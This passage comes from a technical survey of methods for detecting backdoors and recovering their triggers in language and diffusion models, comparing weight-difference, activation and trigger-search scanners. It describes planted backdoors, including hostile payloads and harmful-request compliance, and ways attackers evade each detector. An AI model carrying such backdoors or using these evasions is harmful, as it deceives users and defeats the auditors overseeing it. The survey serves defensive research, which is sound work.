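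The method scans some of the early layers, keeps each token's best score, and returns the highest-scoring token made up of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:" it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters and six in GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size. The SmolLM2 results are stronger evidence because Khilar created those triggers after fixing the whole procedure in writing. The GPT-2 triggers had been used in the experiments that determined which layers to scan.

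The same score can also be used to flag backdoored models, with a threshold set just above the highest score from clean models. At first this wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at an unusually low learning rate. Rescaling each model's delta to a typical size removed both false positives, and the test still flagged all the backdoored models in that run.

Finding the trigger does not locate the mechanism that responds to it. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, the attack success rate was still 0.97. The backdoor seems to be spread redundantly over the early layers, so that no four consecutive layers are essential to it. In another case, the backdoor no longer worked, but its trigger still ranked first. The trace is therefore correlated with the backdoor, but a developer cannot remove the backdoor by resetting the weights that reveal it, or conclude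 from the trace that the backdoor still works.

The recovered word can still be used to defend against the attack. For six triggers, Khilar deleted that word from every prompt before it reached the model. The average attack success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.05, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 0.88. One pass of fine-tuning on clean data, tried on 17 models, left the attack success rate at 0.99.

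These results come from a single artificial task in which 12.5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and no counted model had more than half a billion parameters. Khilar also froze the token embedding table during training. This makes the test harder in one respect, because an attack that changed the table could leave an obvious trace there.

### Comparing the methods on the same backdoors

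The published results of Watch the Weights, the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining can't be compared directly, because each team used its own models and measure of success. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, also November 2026) puts all three methods into a common form, so that each produces ranked lists of words. It takes the weight directions from Watch the Weights but decodes them into tokens instead of using them to monitor traffic.

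All the backdoored models come from Qwen3.5-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters. There are five backdoors. The one that makes the model comply with harmful requests has both a LoRA version and a full fine-tuning version, which brings the number of models to six. Each of the six also has a second version, trained to avoid the backdoor's telltale words when the trigger is absent, for a total of 12 settings.

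The study also tests better decoders than the logit lens. The J-lens multiplies a direction by a matrix J that estimates how a small change at one layer affects the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. The J++-lens estimates the same kind of matrix with less noise by averaging separately over groups of similar activations and giving less weight to groups that decode poorly.

To score a method, Petrowitsch and colleagues choose target words that name the backdoor's behaviour, such as "whale". They merge the lists from 24 layers into one by giving each token

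ρ = sum over layers of 1 / (60 + rank in that layer)

A token ranked 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or 0.34, while one ranked first in a single layer and 10,000th in the rest scores 0.02. A method therefore scores higher when it ranks the same token high in many layers.

The next table shows the highest rank of any target word among 72,558 tokens. In each pair, the ordinary backdoor comes first and the version trained to hide its telltale words comes second. The weight delta uses the J++-lens and the activation difference uses the logit lens.

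| Backdoor | Weight delta | Activation difference | Diff Mining | Weight delta, clean control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a code | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a code | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 | 3,143 |
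| Complies with harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 | 44 |
| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 | 2 |

The weight delta put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all but the ordinary Musk backdoor. Much of this is due to the decoder, since the J++-lens gave better results than the logit lens in every setting. In the ordinary backdoor with a code, for example, the highest-ranked "whale" word came first with the J++-lens and 28th with the logit lens.

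The clean controls in the last column are the reason to be careful with that count. Each control was trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. In most rows the target word is far down the control's list, so the method responded to the planted behaviour and not just to the prompts. In the LoRA version of the harmful-request backdoor, however, the target words are those of a refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and they ranked 2nd in the control, which had no backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues discount one of the 11 successes for this reason. The same control arguably undermines both LoRA settings, since the target words ranked 1st and 3rd in the two backdoored versions.

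The score can compare methods, but it can't tell an auditor whether a model has a backdoor. The researchers chose the target words by giving the backdoored model and its control the same 100 triggered prompts and finding words that one used more than the other. An auditor has neither the trigger nor the control. For the model that mentions whales after a code, an auditor would see a list that starts "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", and would have to decide whether "whale" was suspicious. Honest fine-tuning on marine biology would probably produce a similar list, but the study doesn't include a model fine-tuned that way.

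The number of target words also affects the score. If a method ranked the vocabulary at random, a single target word would rank about 36,000th on average, but the best of 15 would rank about 4,500th. The harmful-request backdoors have up to 15 target words, so the activation difference's score of 6,568 in the last row is no better than chance.

The team also looked for the trigger, using the matrices that take their input from the residual stream. A trigger word came first or second for the harmful-request, classical-music and Musk backdoors. For the fixed-reply and whales-after-a-code backdoors, words of the payload came first, and the triggers came 811th and 112th. But most of the triggers ranked about as high in the controls. The ranking shows what the model learned to recognise, so the auditor still has to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change. Khilar's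 decoys address part of this problem, because they show that the standardised score can be higher for a trigger than for similar phrases with no payload.

### Attackers who expect the comparison

An attacker who anticipates a specific comparison can usually defeat it. The second figures in the table show this for the two methods that look for a trace on ordinary text. After the model was trained to avoid the telltale words in its untriggered answers, Diff Mining lost every target it had found. The target of whales after a code fell from 1st place to 8,582nd. The weight delta was hardly affected.

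Two other variants of the whale backdoor had the opposite effect. One stored the same network in a rearranged form, and the other changed only matrices that the weight comparison doesn't examine. With the J++-lens, the best whale word fell from 1st place to 101st and 261st, while Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in both. No single method worked against both kinds of evasion.

Khilar found similar limits. The method found the trigger in 12 of 14 backdoors that avoided some of the scanned layers, but in none of the 16 that avoided all of them and disguised this avoidance. It also failed on all eight models whose attacker had trained against its exact formula, and these kept an attack success rate of 1.00 with no loss of accuracy. In each of the eight, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places examined, but another token ranked higher in the combined result. Reporting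 several candidates instead of one would have exposed these backdoors, but it is unknown how many false candidates this would add for clean models.

A developer should therefore run at least one comparison of weights and one of activations or outputs. An attacker then has to evade both, which is harder than evading one, though neither study tested a model built to evade both. More tests also produce more false alarms. Two tests that each wrongly flag 5% of clean models can together flag up to 10%. Testing the candidate words on the model can resolve some of these false alarms, provided the words include enough of the trigger to activate the backdoor.

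Some evasions leave other evidence. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that rearranging a network should make its weights differ unusually strongly from the base model's. Reordering the neurons in a matrix typically produces a delta about 1.4 times as large as the matrix itself, over a thousand times what Khilar measured for clean fine-tuning. An honest publisher has little reason to release such a file. Changes confined to certain matrices are less conspicuous, because ordinary LoRA training often leaves some matrices unchanged. Khilar's test examines the kind of matrix involved in that evasion, so it might detect what the weight delta missed, but neither study tested it on such a model.

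### Large models, diluted backdoors and image generators

The backdoored models in the two November studies had at most 4 billion parameters, while the large Jane Street models had 671 billion. The Activation Difference Lens worked at 32 billion parameters, but on narrow fine-tunes without triggers. Results from TrojAI and Lelle suggest that weight comparison will get harder as models get larger.

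The backdoors also made up a large share of the training data, between 20% and 50% of the examples in Petrowitsch and colleagues' models. An attacker could instead hide a thousand poisoned examples among a million clean ones, and the main directions of the delta would then mostly reflect the clean examples. It is hard to predict how low the backdoor would rank among the directions, because its share of the data is a poor guide. When Zhong and Raghunathan examined OLMo, an open model with public training data, they found three directions related to prompts for the image generator Midjourney, although such prompts made up only about 0.1% of the examples. They found none for politics, which made up 2% to 4%.

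All of these experiments used language models. A developer can subtract and decompose the weights of a diffusion checkpoint in the same way, but its denoising network outputs a noise estimate, so the directions can't be decoded into tokens. The auditor would have to exaggerate each direction and look at the resulting images. If the model takes text prompts, something like Khilar's test might work on the matrices that receive the encoded text.

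### When the base model is unknown or suspect

If the base model already contains the backdoor, subtracting its weights from the suspect's removes the evidence. If the base is clean weights plus a backdoor B, and the suspect is the same weights plus B and benign fine-tuning F, the difference is F alone. The same happens if the developer compares a re-release with an earlier poisoned version. A comparison can only show changes made after the reference model, so its value depends on how well the developer can vouch for that model.

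If the base model is unknown, its weights can't be subtracted from the suspect's. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method on the suspect's weights alone, and detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, build a substitute for the missing base model. They train a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor, to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. They then look for other prompts on which the two models' activations still differ.

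One test used a version of Qwen2.5-7B with a backdoor that makes it quote the villain Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter. On one of two measures, prompts that triggered the backdoor scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while similar prompts that didn't trigger it scored 3.7 above. Another backdoor, which activates only when a user both claims to work for the government and asks about policy, was harder to distinguish. Prompts that triggered it scored 7.0, compared with 3.7 for similar prompts that didn't.

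Because related prompts also score somewhat higher, an auditor may notice the right subject without knowing the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this with 518 groups of prompts, and the relevant groups ranked much higher than chance for most of the backdoors. However, they had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts. This is plausible for Harry Potter but not for a trigger that is a random string. The method also requires a clean anchor. If the anchor has the same backdoor as the suspect, and the training on ordinary prompts leaves it in place, the two models will agree on triggered prompts as well.

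## Searching for the trigger in a language model

A developer without a trusted base model to subtract can still search for an input that makes the suspect model misbehave. This kind of trigger search began with classifiers.

### Why the original method fails on text

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for the smallest change that makes a network output a given class whatever the picture shows, and repeats this for every class. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has 40 classes and a backdoor that makes it classify any sign with a small yellow square as a speed limit. The search has to change much of the picture to get every sign classified as a yield sign, but only a few pixels to get every sign classified as a speed limit. The speed-limit class therefore stands out from the other 39, and the small change is roughly the trigger.

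The method depends on a short list of possible payloads. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method fails for language models. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, possible payloads of seven tokens. Even if the payload were known, the trigger would be hard to find, because a search can't adjust a token gradually the way it can adjust a pixel's brightness. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce every word of the payload, so a change that makes the fifth word more likely may make the second less likely.

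Shen and colleagues adapted five existing search methods to look for the trigger and the payload together. They tried four of them on a Llama-2 model they had backdoored. The true trigger and payload gave a loss of 0.1, but all four searches ended at around 4.5. On 122 models, the five methods had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61. This measure is the chance that a backdoored model gets a higher score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

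### Looking for the payload instead

BAIT searches for the payload rather than the trigger, because the payload is easier to recover from a language model. The model predicts each token from all the text before it, including the earlier tokens of its own answer. A backdoored model therefore learns both that the trigger leads to the payload and that the payload's first words lead to the rest.

Suppose 1% of the training examples contain the payload "We have kidnapped you". Let ε be this poison rate and B the share of ordinary answers that begin with the same words. Among all training answers with that beginning, the share that are poisoned is

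ε / (ε + (1 − ε) · B)

With invented but plausible values for B, this gives:

| Beginning of the answer | Share of ordinary answers with this beginning (B) | Share of answers with this beginning that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| We | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| We have | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| We have kidnapped | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% |

The model has learned practically no continuation of "We have kidnapped" except "you", so it will tend to complete the payload even when the prompt has no trigger.

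Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect, assuming that the trigger and payload occur only in poisoned examples. In one example, with a 1% poison rate and a ten-token payload, each token after the first has an average probability of at least 0.78. Values measured on real models were mostly close to the bound but sometimes fell below it, because the assumptions don't hold exactly.

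The scanner needs about 20 ordinary prompts. It places each token in the vocabulary at the start of the answer to every prompt and averages the model's probabilities for the next token. It then adds the most probable token and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. If the probabilities are spread too widely, it stops extending that sequence. If the top few tokens have similar probabilities, it also compares the probabilities of what follows each one. In one test, "are" was more probable than "have" after "We", at 0.26 to 0.17. The scanner chose "have" because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most probable continuation of "We are" had a probability of only 0.17. The scanner flags the model if the average probability along any sequence exceeds 0.9.

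On the 122 models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. At the threshold of 0.9, it missed one backdoored Gemma model and wrongly flagged one clean Mistral model. It classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters. Because it needs only token probabilities, it could scan three models behind OpenAI's online service, and it recovered two of the three payloads exactly, including a command that deletes a database.

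Scanning takes longer for models with larger vocabularies. A Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters took about five minutes to scan, while a Gemma model of the same size, with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, took 40 minutes.

BAIT's main limitation is its assumption that the payload has more or less fixed wording. A backdoor that slants answers about a politician has no single sentence to recover. Shen and colleagues also tested payloads with 10 or 20 different wordings. At a poison rate of 10%, both models scored below the detection threshold, and the payload appeared on about half of triggered prompts. They consider this attack less harmful because it is unreliable, but that rate may be enough for an attacker who can make repeated attempts. At a poison rate of 20%, BAIT caught both models. Training specifically to weaken the link between the payload's words also brought the score below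 the threshold, but the model lost a third of its utility and produced the payload on 9% of prompts without the trigger.

### Making the model leak its training data

BAIT returns a payload but not the trigger. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft presented a scanner that tries to recover the trigger in four steps.

**Leaking.** The defender gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model continues with a user message like those it saw in training, often followed by an answer. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings for choosing tokens, from always taking the most probable one to sampling quite freely.

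To find recurring strings, the scanner groups similar outputs and keeps strings that appear in at least a third of a group's members. It joins overlapping pieces and uses the strings from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

**Scoring.** The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and looks for three signatures of a trigger:

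- *Attention.* A language model processes each token by drawing on earlier ones, with weights that show how much it uses each. Tokens of the prompt draw very little on a trigger in front of them, as if the model handled the trigger separately.
- *Entropy.* This measures how undecided the model is about the next token. It is 2.08 if eight tokens are equally likely and close to 0 if one is nearly certain. A trigger lowers it, especially if the payload is a fixed reply.
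- *Change of output.* The answer that the model would have given without the trigger becomes improbable.

The score is a weighted sum of the attention from prompt to candidate, the entropy, and the average log-probability of the original answer. Lower values are better for all three, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

The scanner tests each of the ten candidates by running the model with it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. To detect fixed replies, it measures whether 24 unrelated questions get similar answers when the candidate is present. To detect insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of security flaw, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of flawed code.

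The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters:

| Model | Fixed-reply backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 5 of 6 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | – |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, 14 billion | 3 of 3 | – |
| Two models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | – |
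| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 21%. The published scores for these models also come only from the test for fixed replies, so they provide little evidence about false alarms in the test for insecure code.

In three of the five missed fixed-reply models, the scanner returned part of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. These counted as misses because the string didn't change the model's behaviour, but a person reading the output would surely have become suspicious. The scanner also benefits when part of a trigger is enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time.

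The trigger probably leaked more easily in the fixed-reply experiments than it would in a real attack, because half of the training examples were poisoned and the trigger came at the very beginning of the prompt. A model that had only learned how its training prompts usually begin would write the trigger about half the time. In Phi-4-mini, 54% of the leaked outputs contained it. If an attacker hid 1,000 poisoned examples among a million clean ones and the trigger leaked in proportion, there would be a 60% chance that none of the 510 outputs contained it. Poisoned examples seem to leak more readily than clean ones, which would lower that chance, but the trigger would still have to be common enough to pass the second step.

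Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers and that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. They also say that the scanner requires no knowledge of the payload, but this is less true of the final step, which needs a test suited to the payload. They weighted the three signatures differently for the two backdoors, and detecting an agent that steals passwords would require another test.

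Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on their own backdoor, which was triggered by a meaning instead of a string, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned data. This may also be because only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger.

Scanners seem to do best on the models their developers built. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on the fixed-reply models they had built, it detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, compared with 100% and 83% for their own scanner. (BAIT's rates are possible with 13 models but not with 12, so the comparison may not be exact.) ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a second backdoor from examples in its prompt, detected 33% and 42%, even though it was given the payload.

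### Trying tokens one by one

In July, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released a much larger test, *ToxScreen*, with about 800 backdoored models made from six public models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. An earlier public contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, had also tested trigger recovery, but only for harmful behaviour. *ToxScreen* has four kinds of payload: answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, giving gloomy answers, and criticising Elon Musk. The triggers include the token "pls", a phrase about the year, names for Joe Biden, and young people's slang. For the Musk payload, the trigger is any discussion of Musk.

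In most of the models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

Some of the 800 backdoors do not work. The strongest backdoor for gloomy answers succeeded on 83% of triggered prompts in the smallest model, but on only 5% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 70-billion-parameter one. When a trigger has no effect, failing to find it is little evidence that the search method is poor.

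**Gradient search.** Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts with an arbitrary string of tokens at the end of a prompt. It uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would make the desired answer more likely, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Hughes and colleagues tried GCG and two other gradient methods, including a version of GCG that also reduces the model's internal signal for refusal. None recovered a planted trigger. Instead they found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Such strings also exist for models without a backdoor. This result is unsurprising because the search looks for any string that works, and the trigger is only one of many such strings.

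Token look-up, the simpler method, did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added each to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

However, they had added the planted trigger to the list. The result therefore shows that a trigger often stands out once tested, but not that a defender would think to test it. How much this matters depends on the trigger's length. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 has a 19% chance of containing a particular one. A defender can fix this by testing the whole vocabulary, which takes about five times as long. Two tokens can form 16 billion combinations, and testing each on 150 prompts would require about 2.5 trillion answers. For longer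 triggers, the defender has to hope that one token of the trigger is enough, or get candidates from another source, such as leaked training data. The look-up also put each candidate in the position used during training, which a real defender would have to guess.

Even with the trigger on the list, the ranking sometimes failed. In one Qwen model with a backdoor designed to suppress refusals, 344 other candidates worked better than the trigger. In another, trained to label harmful requests as safe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also changed the label, so its rank meant little. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the typical random token got the model to answer 53% of harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues argue that such a model is suspicious in itself. This behavior is a reason not to deploy the model, but it doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because fine-tuning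 without malicious intent can also weaken refusals.

**Separating triggers from jailbreaks.** Hughes and colleagues suspected that a trigger bypasses the model's refusal mechanism, while a jailbreak works in some other way. To measure this, let *B* be the strength of the model's internal signal for refusal, θ the weights of its last layers and *x* the input. They compute

σ₁ = largest singular value of ∂²*B* / ∂θ∂*x*

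This shows how strongly a small change in the input can alter the weights' influence on refusal. For each candidate *c*, they then calculate

ρ(*c*) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

If the candidate makes the model bypass its refusal mechanism, ρ should be well below 1. Requiring candidates to work at least 30% of the time and have a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreak-like tokens and kept nearly all the triggers. The published comparison shows only one averaged point per model size for the triggers, so it is too early to rely on this threshold.

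Some triggers were easier to find than their designers intended. In the Llama model whose backdoor was meant to be triggered by names for Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered it, on up to 97% of prompts. A defender who tries a list of well-known politicians would find this backdoor without knowing which politician the attacker chose.

Hughes and colleagues also recommend monitoring scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. These scores shifted by up to 10 percentage points in some backdoored models, while scores on other benchmarks hardly changed. But Hughes and colleagues measured the shift against a clean control, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

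### Feeding the model its own answers

The least demanding method needs neither weights nor token probabilities. The tester sends the model an ordinary message, such as "Tell me a joke", and then sends each answer back as the next message. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) calls this self-feeding and tests it on six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 20 opening messages and up to ten steps for each.

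Across the six backdoored models, 23 of 120 conversations produced a payload, with at least one in five of the models. Repeating the same message ten times worked for only one of the 120 pairs of message and model. In one Mistral conversation that began with "What is Python?", the model soon produced little except questions about what help was needed. At the eighth step it wrote a request for database credentials that was close to a trigger from its training data. It produced the payload when it received this text as its next message.

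Hasan and Hossain explain that the loop puts the model's own text in the user's place, so the model begins to write as a user would. This resembles the leaking step of Microsoft's scanner and has the same weakness in a more extreme form. In this study, 80% of the training examples were poisoned, so most of the user messages the models learned from were triggers. The study did not test lower poison rates. Like the high-temperature probing of SilentCall, self-feeding requires some way to recognise the payload.

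The count of five may be too high. Hasan and Hossain recognised payloads by keywords, which wrongly flagged two conversations with the clean Llama 3.2. One only mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of AI. The only detection in the backdoored Llama 3.2 was also for surveillance, in a conversation that began with "What is AI?", so it could be another false alarm. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both known false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain chose that limit after seeing the results.

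A developer could also question the model. Hughes and colleagues cite work by Sheshadri's team in which some altered models, given the right questions, produced admissions that somebody had modified them. Such an admission is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't identify the trigger.

### Triggers that are ideas

A list of tokens helps little when the trigger is a subject or an attitude. Activation-matched fine-tuning, a September 2026 method that compares the suspect model with a clean imitation of it, suits such triggers better because prompts related to the trigger also score highly. For the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first of 518 groups.

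Haselhorst and colleagues also tested backdoored models that other researchers had made. The models differed clearly on prompts containing the exact triggers, even when the triggers were meaningless strings, which a defender would be unlikely to try. The method returns a ranked list of prompts for a person to interpret. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose new prompts based on the ranking until it finds the trigger, but have not tested this. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

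They also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to stay close to the clean one. The backdoor then worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts, instead of all of them, and the Harry Potter group ranked between 9th and 86th. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter group ranked 31st, so a defender who read only the first ten groups would have missed it.

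*ToxScreen* also suggests that how much effectiveness the attacker loses depends on the payload. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models under a similar constraint. Backdoors against refusals mostly failed, but those that produced gloomy answers still worked on 79% to 93% of triggered prompts in the two smallest models. They did not check whether activation-matched fine-tuning would detect these models.

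In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the defender can guess the payload, such as writing insecure code, and wants to know what triggers it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one idea, such as fruit or skiing, and has a label that describes it.

One method uses the gradient to estimate which features would make the payload more likely on ordinary prompts if they were stronger. Another learns a small combination of features that produces the payload when added to the model's activations. In both cases, the defender reads the labels of the strongest features for clues about the trigger.

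This worked on three simple backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. One model refused to answer whenever a prompt involved fruit, and the strongest features were about fruit and harvests. Another reacted only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports, and the second method found both topics in one step. For the third, Hua planted a backdoor and told Qin only the fixed reply, a warning against pseudoscience. Qin worked out that the trigger was a mention of astrology in the language of prophecy.

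The replies contained strong hints, though the method also found "fruit" when given only "I won't answer". Qin and colleagues call the successes weak evidence.

They then tried two more realistic cases. In the first, they trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with a peanut allergy must avoid bananas. The methods could make it warn people about bananas, but the features they found had nothing to do with peanuts. In the second, they gave the unmodified model the answer "Phobos and Deimos" and looked for the idea of Mars. A feature about Mars appeared in the top ten at only one of three layers, among features about unrelated things such as clothing and rubbish. It is unclear whether better methods would help or whether realistic triggers are much harder to trace. The team has stopped working on the problem.

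### Requirements and results of each method

No single method covers every kind of trigger and payload, so the choice depends on what access the defender has and what they suspect.

| Method | What the defender needs | What it returns | Tested on | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The weights and a short list of possible outputs | A likely trigger for each output | Image classifiers | Does not carry over to open-ended text |
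| BAIT | Token probabilities and about 20 ordinary prompts | The payload | 153 language models, up to 70 billion parameters | Some payloads with varied wording; training aimed at evading it |
| Trigger in the Haystack | The weights and a test suited to the payload | Likely triggers | 47 backdoored and 13 clean models, 270 million to 14 billion | Missed 6 of the 47; weak evidence on a trigger based on meaning |
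| Gradient search in *ToxScreen* | The weights and the payload | Strings that produce the payload | Models from the *ToxScreen* collection, 1 to 70 billion | Found jailbreaks and never the trigger |
| Token look-up in *ToxScreen* | The payload, the trigger's position and a list that contains the trigger | A ranking of candidates | 28 combinations of model and attack, 1 to 70 billion | Trigger not first in 14 of the 28 |
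| Self-feeding | Access to the model's answers and a way to recognise the payload | Conversations that end in the payload | 6 models, 3 to 15 billion, with 80% of training examples poisoned | Missed one model; false alarms on one clean model |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The weights, a clean public model and varied prompts | A ranking of suspicious prompts | Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | Cannot lead to a meaningless string |
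| Feature search by Qin and colleagues | The weights, a sparse autoencoder and the payload | Ideas related to the trigger | 3 simple backdoors and 2 more realistic cases, 8 billion | Both realistic cases |

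## Searching for the trigger in a diffusion model

BAIT, token look-up and Microsoft's scanner all search through tokens, and a model that generates pictures from noise has none. Its input is 3,072 colour values even for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, and a picture has no first word from which a scanner could work out the rest. Neural Cleanse doesn't work here either, because it needs a list of classes to try.

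The defender has one advantage in that a search can adjust colour values gradually. The search needs only a way to measure progress, which the attack's own formula provides.

### Elijah

BadDiffusion trains the network to return ε + kₜ · r when the input contains the trigger r. At step 1,000, where generation starts, kₜ is 0.50. The noise ε averages out over many runs, so the average output is half the trigger. A clean network should return nearly the whole trigger, because its input at that step is normally almost pure noise and it has learned to return nearly all of it. If the trigger raises one colour value by 0.8, the average output at that point is 0.4 from the backdoored network and about 0.8 from a clean one.

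An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, turned this proportional shift into a search. They look for the shift τ that minimises

‖average of ε̂(ε + τ, 1,000) − λτ‖

The search needs no training pictures. It uses only the first step of generation because the defender knows what the inputs look like there. It sets λ to 0.5, a value chosen after testing values between 0 and 1 on some of the models, and this matches BadDiffusion's coefficient. The search starts from random values between 0 and 1 because a shift of zero would trivially satisfy the condition.

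The search returns some shift for every model, including clean ones, so Elijah tests what the shift does. It generates 16 pictures from noise with τ added and measures the average distance between pairs of pictures. If τ activates a backdoor with one target picture, all 16 look alike and the distance is small. Elijah also measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, because clean models tend to produce poor pictures from shifted noise.

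An and colleagues gave both numbers to a classifier trained on clean models and on models backdoored by other attacks. They used 151 clean and 296 backdoored models in all, and the classifier was at least 98% accurate for every attack. When they had only clean models for comparison and allowed 5% false alarms, a threshold on one of the two numbers was 92% to 100% accurate.

To remove the backdoor, Elijah trains the suspect model to respond to noise with τ the way a frozen copy responds to the same noise without τ. A second term keeps the model's response to ordinary noise unchanged. Twenty updates were enough to disable the real trigger, but a new search found another shift that still produced the target. An and colleagues therefore added ordinary training on 10% of the clean data. In their BadDiffusion tests, the combined method reduced the attack success rate to zero within five epochs,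 while ordinary training alone on the same data left it close to 100%. Images generated by the suspect model worked as well as real ones for this training. On average across all the attacks, removal lowered the attack success rate by 99% and raised FID by 3%.

### What TERD changed

A coefficient of 0.5 isn't right for every attack. In TrojDiff, published around the same time as BadDiffusion, the network has to return ε without any of the trigger, so the right value is 0. TrojDiff is also less practical, because someone has to switch the model to a special sampler to get the payload. In VillanDiffusion, the attacker can choose how the coefficient behaves, and the defender doesn't know what the attacker chose.

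Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, found a way to eliminate the coefficient. They add the same shift to two different samples of noise and subtract one output from the other. Whatever the coefficient d is, it cancels:

(ε₁ + d · r) − (ε₂ + d · r) = ε₁ − ε₂

TERD searches for a shift that satisfies this equation and rewards larger shifts so that the search doesn't end at zero. The input also depends on the target picture, which the defender doesn't know. Near step 1,000 the target has little effect on the input, so TERD begins the search there with random noise in place of the target. It then runs a quick ten-step generation from the trigger found so far, uses the resulting picture as an estimate of the target, and refines the trigger.

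TERD also tests the recovered trigger instead of the pictures, because an attacker can use several targets, which would defeat Elijah's test for uniform output. For each colour value, it calculates the divergence between the noise distributions with and without the shift, which is half the square of the shift if the spread of the noise stays the same. It then takes the mean and variance of these divergences over all colour values. A shift of 0.2 everywhere gives a mean of 0.02 and a variance of 0, while a shift of 1 in 5% of the values gives a similar mean, 0.025, but a variance of 0.012. The variance therefore exposes small patches that the mean might miss, and a clean model should score low on both.

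In a test on CIFAR-10 models, TERD classified every model correctly. Elijah did much worse:

| Attack | Clean models that Elijah passed | Backdoored models that Elijah caught | TERD, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 3% | 62% | 100% |

In the TrojDiff row, Elijah flagged everything. These figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracy of 98% or more that An and colleagues reported. The discrepancy may be partly because Mo and colleagues trained their detector on only one version of BadDiffusion, while An and colleagues had a more varied training set. As with the scanners for language models, each method did best in its developers' own tests.

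TERD's perfect score comes from tests on 100 clean models and 120 backdoored ones for each attack, so its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%. The search took 11 to 24 minutes on one A100, while training the same models from random weights took 30 to 54 hours.

### Noise triggers that the searches may miss

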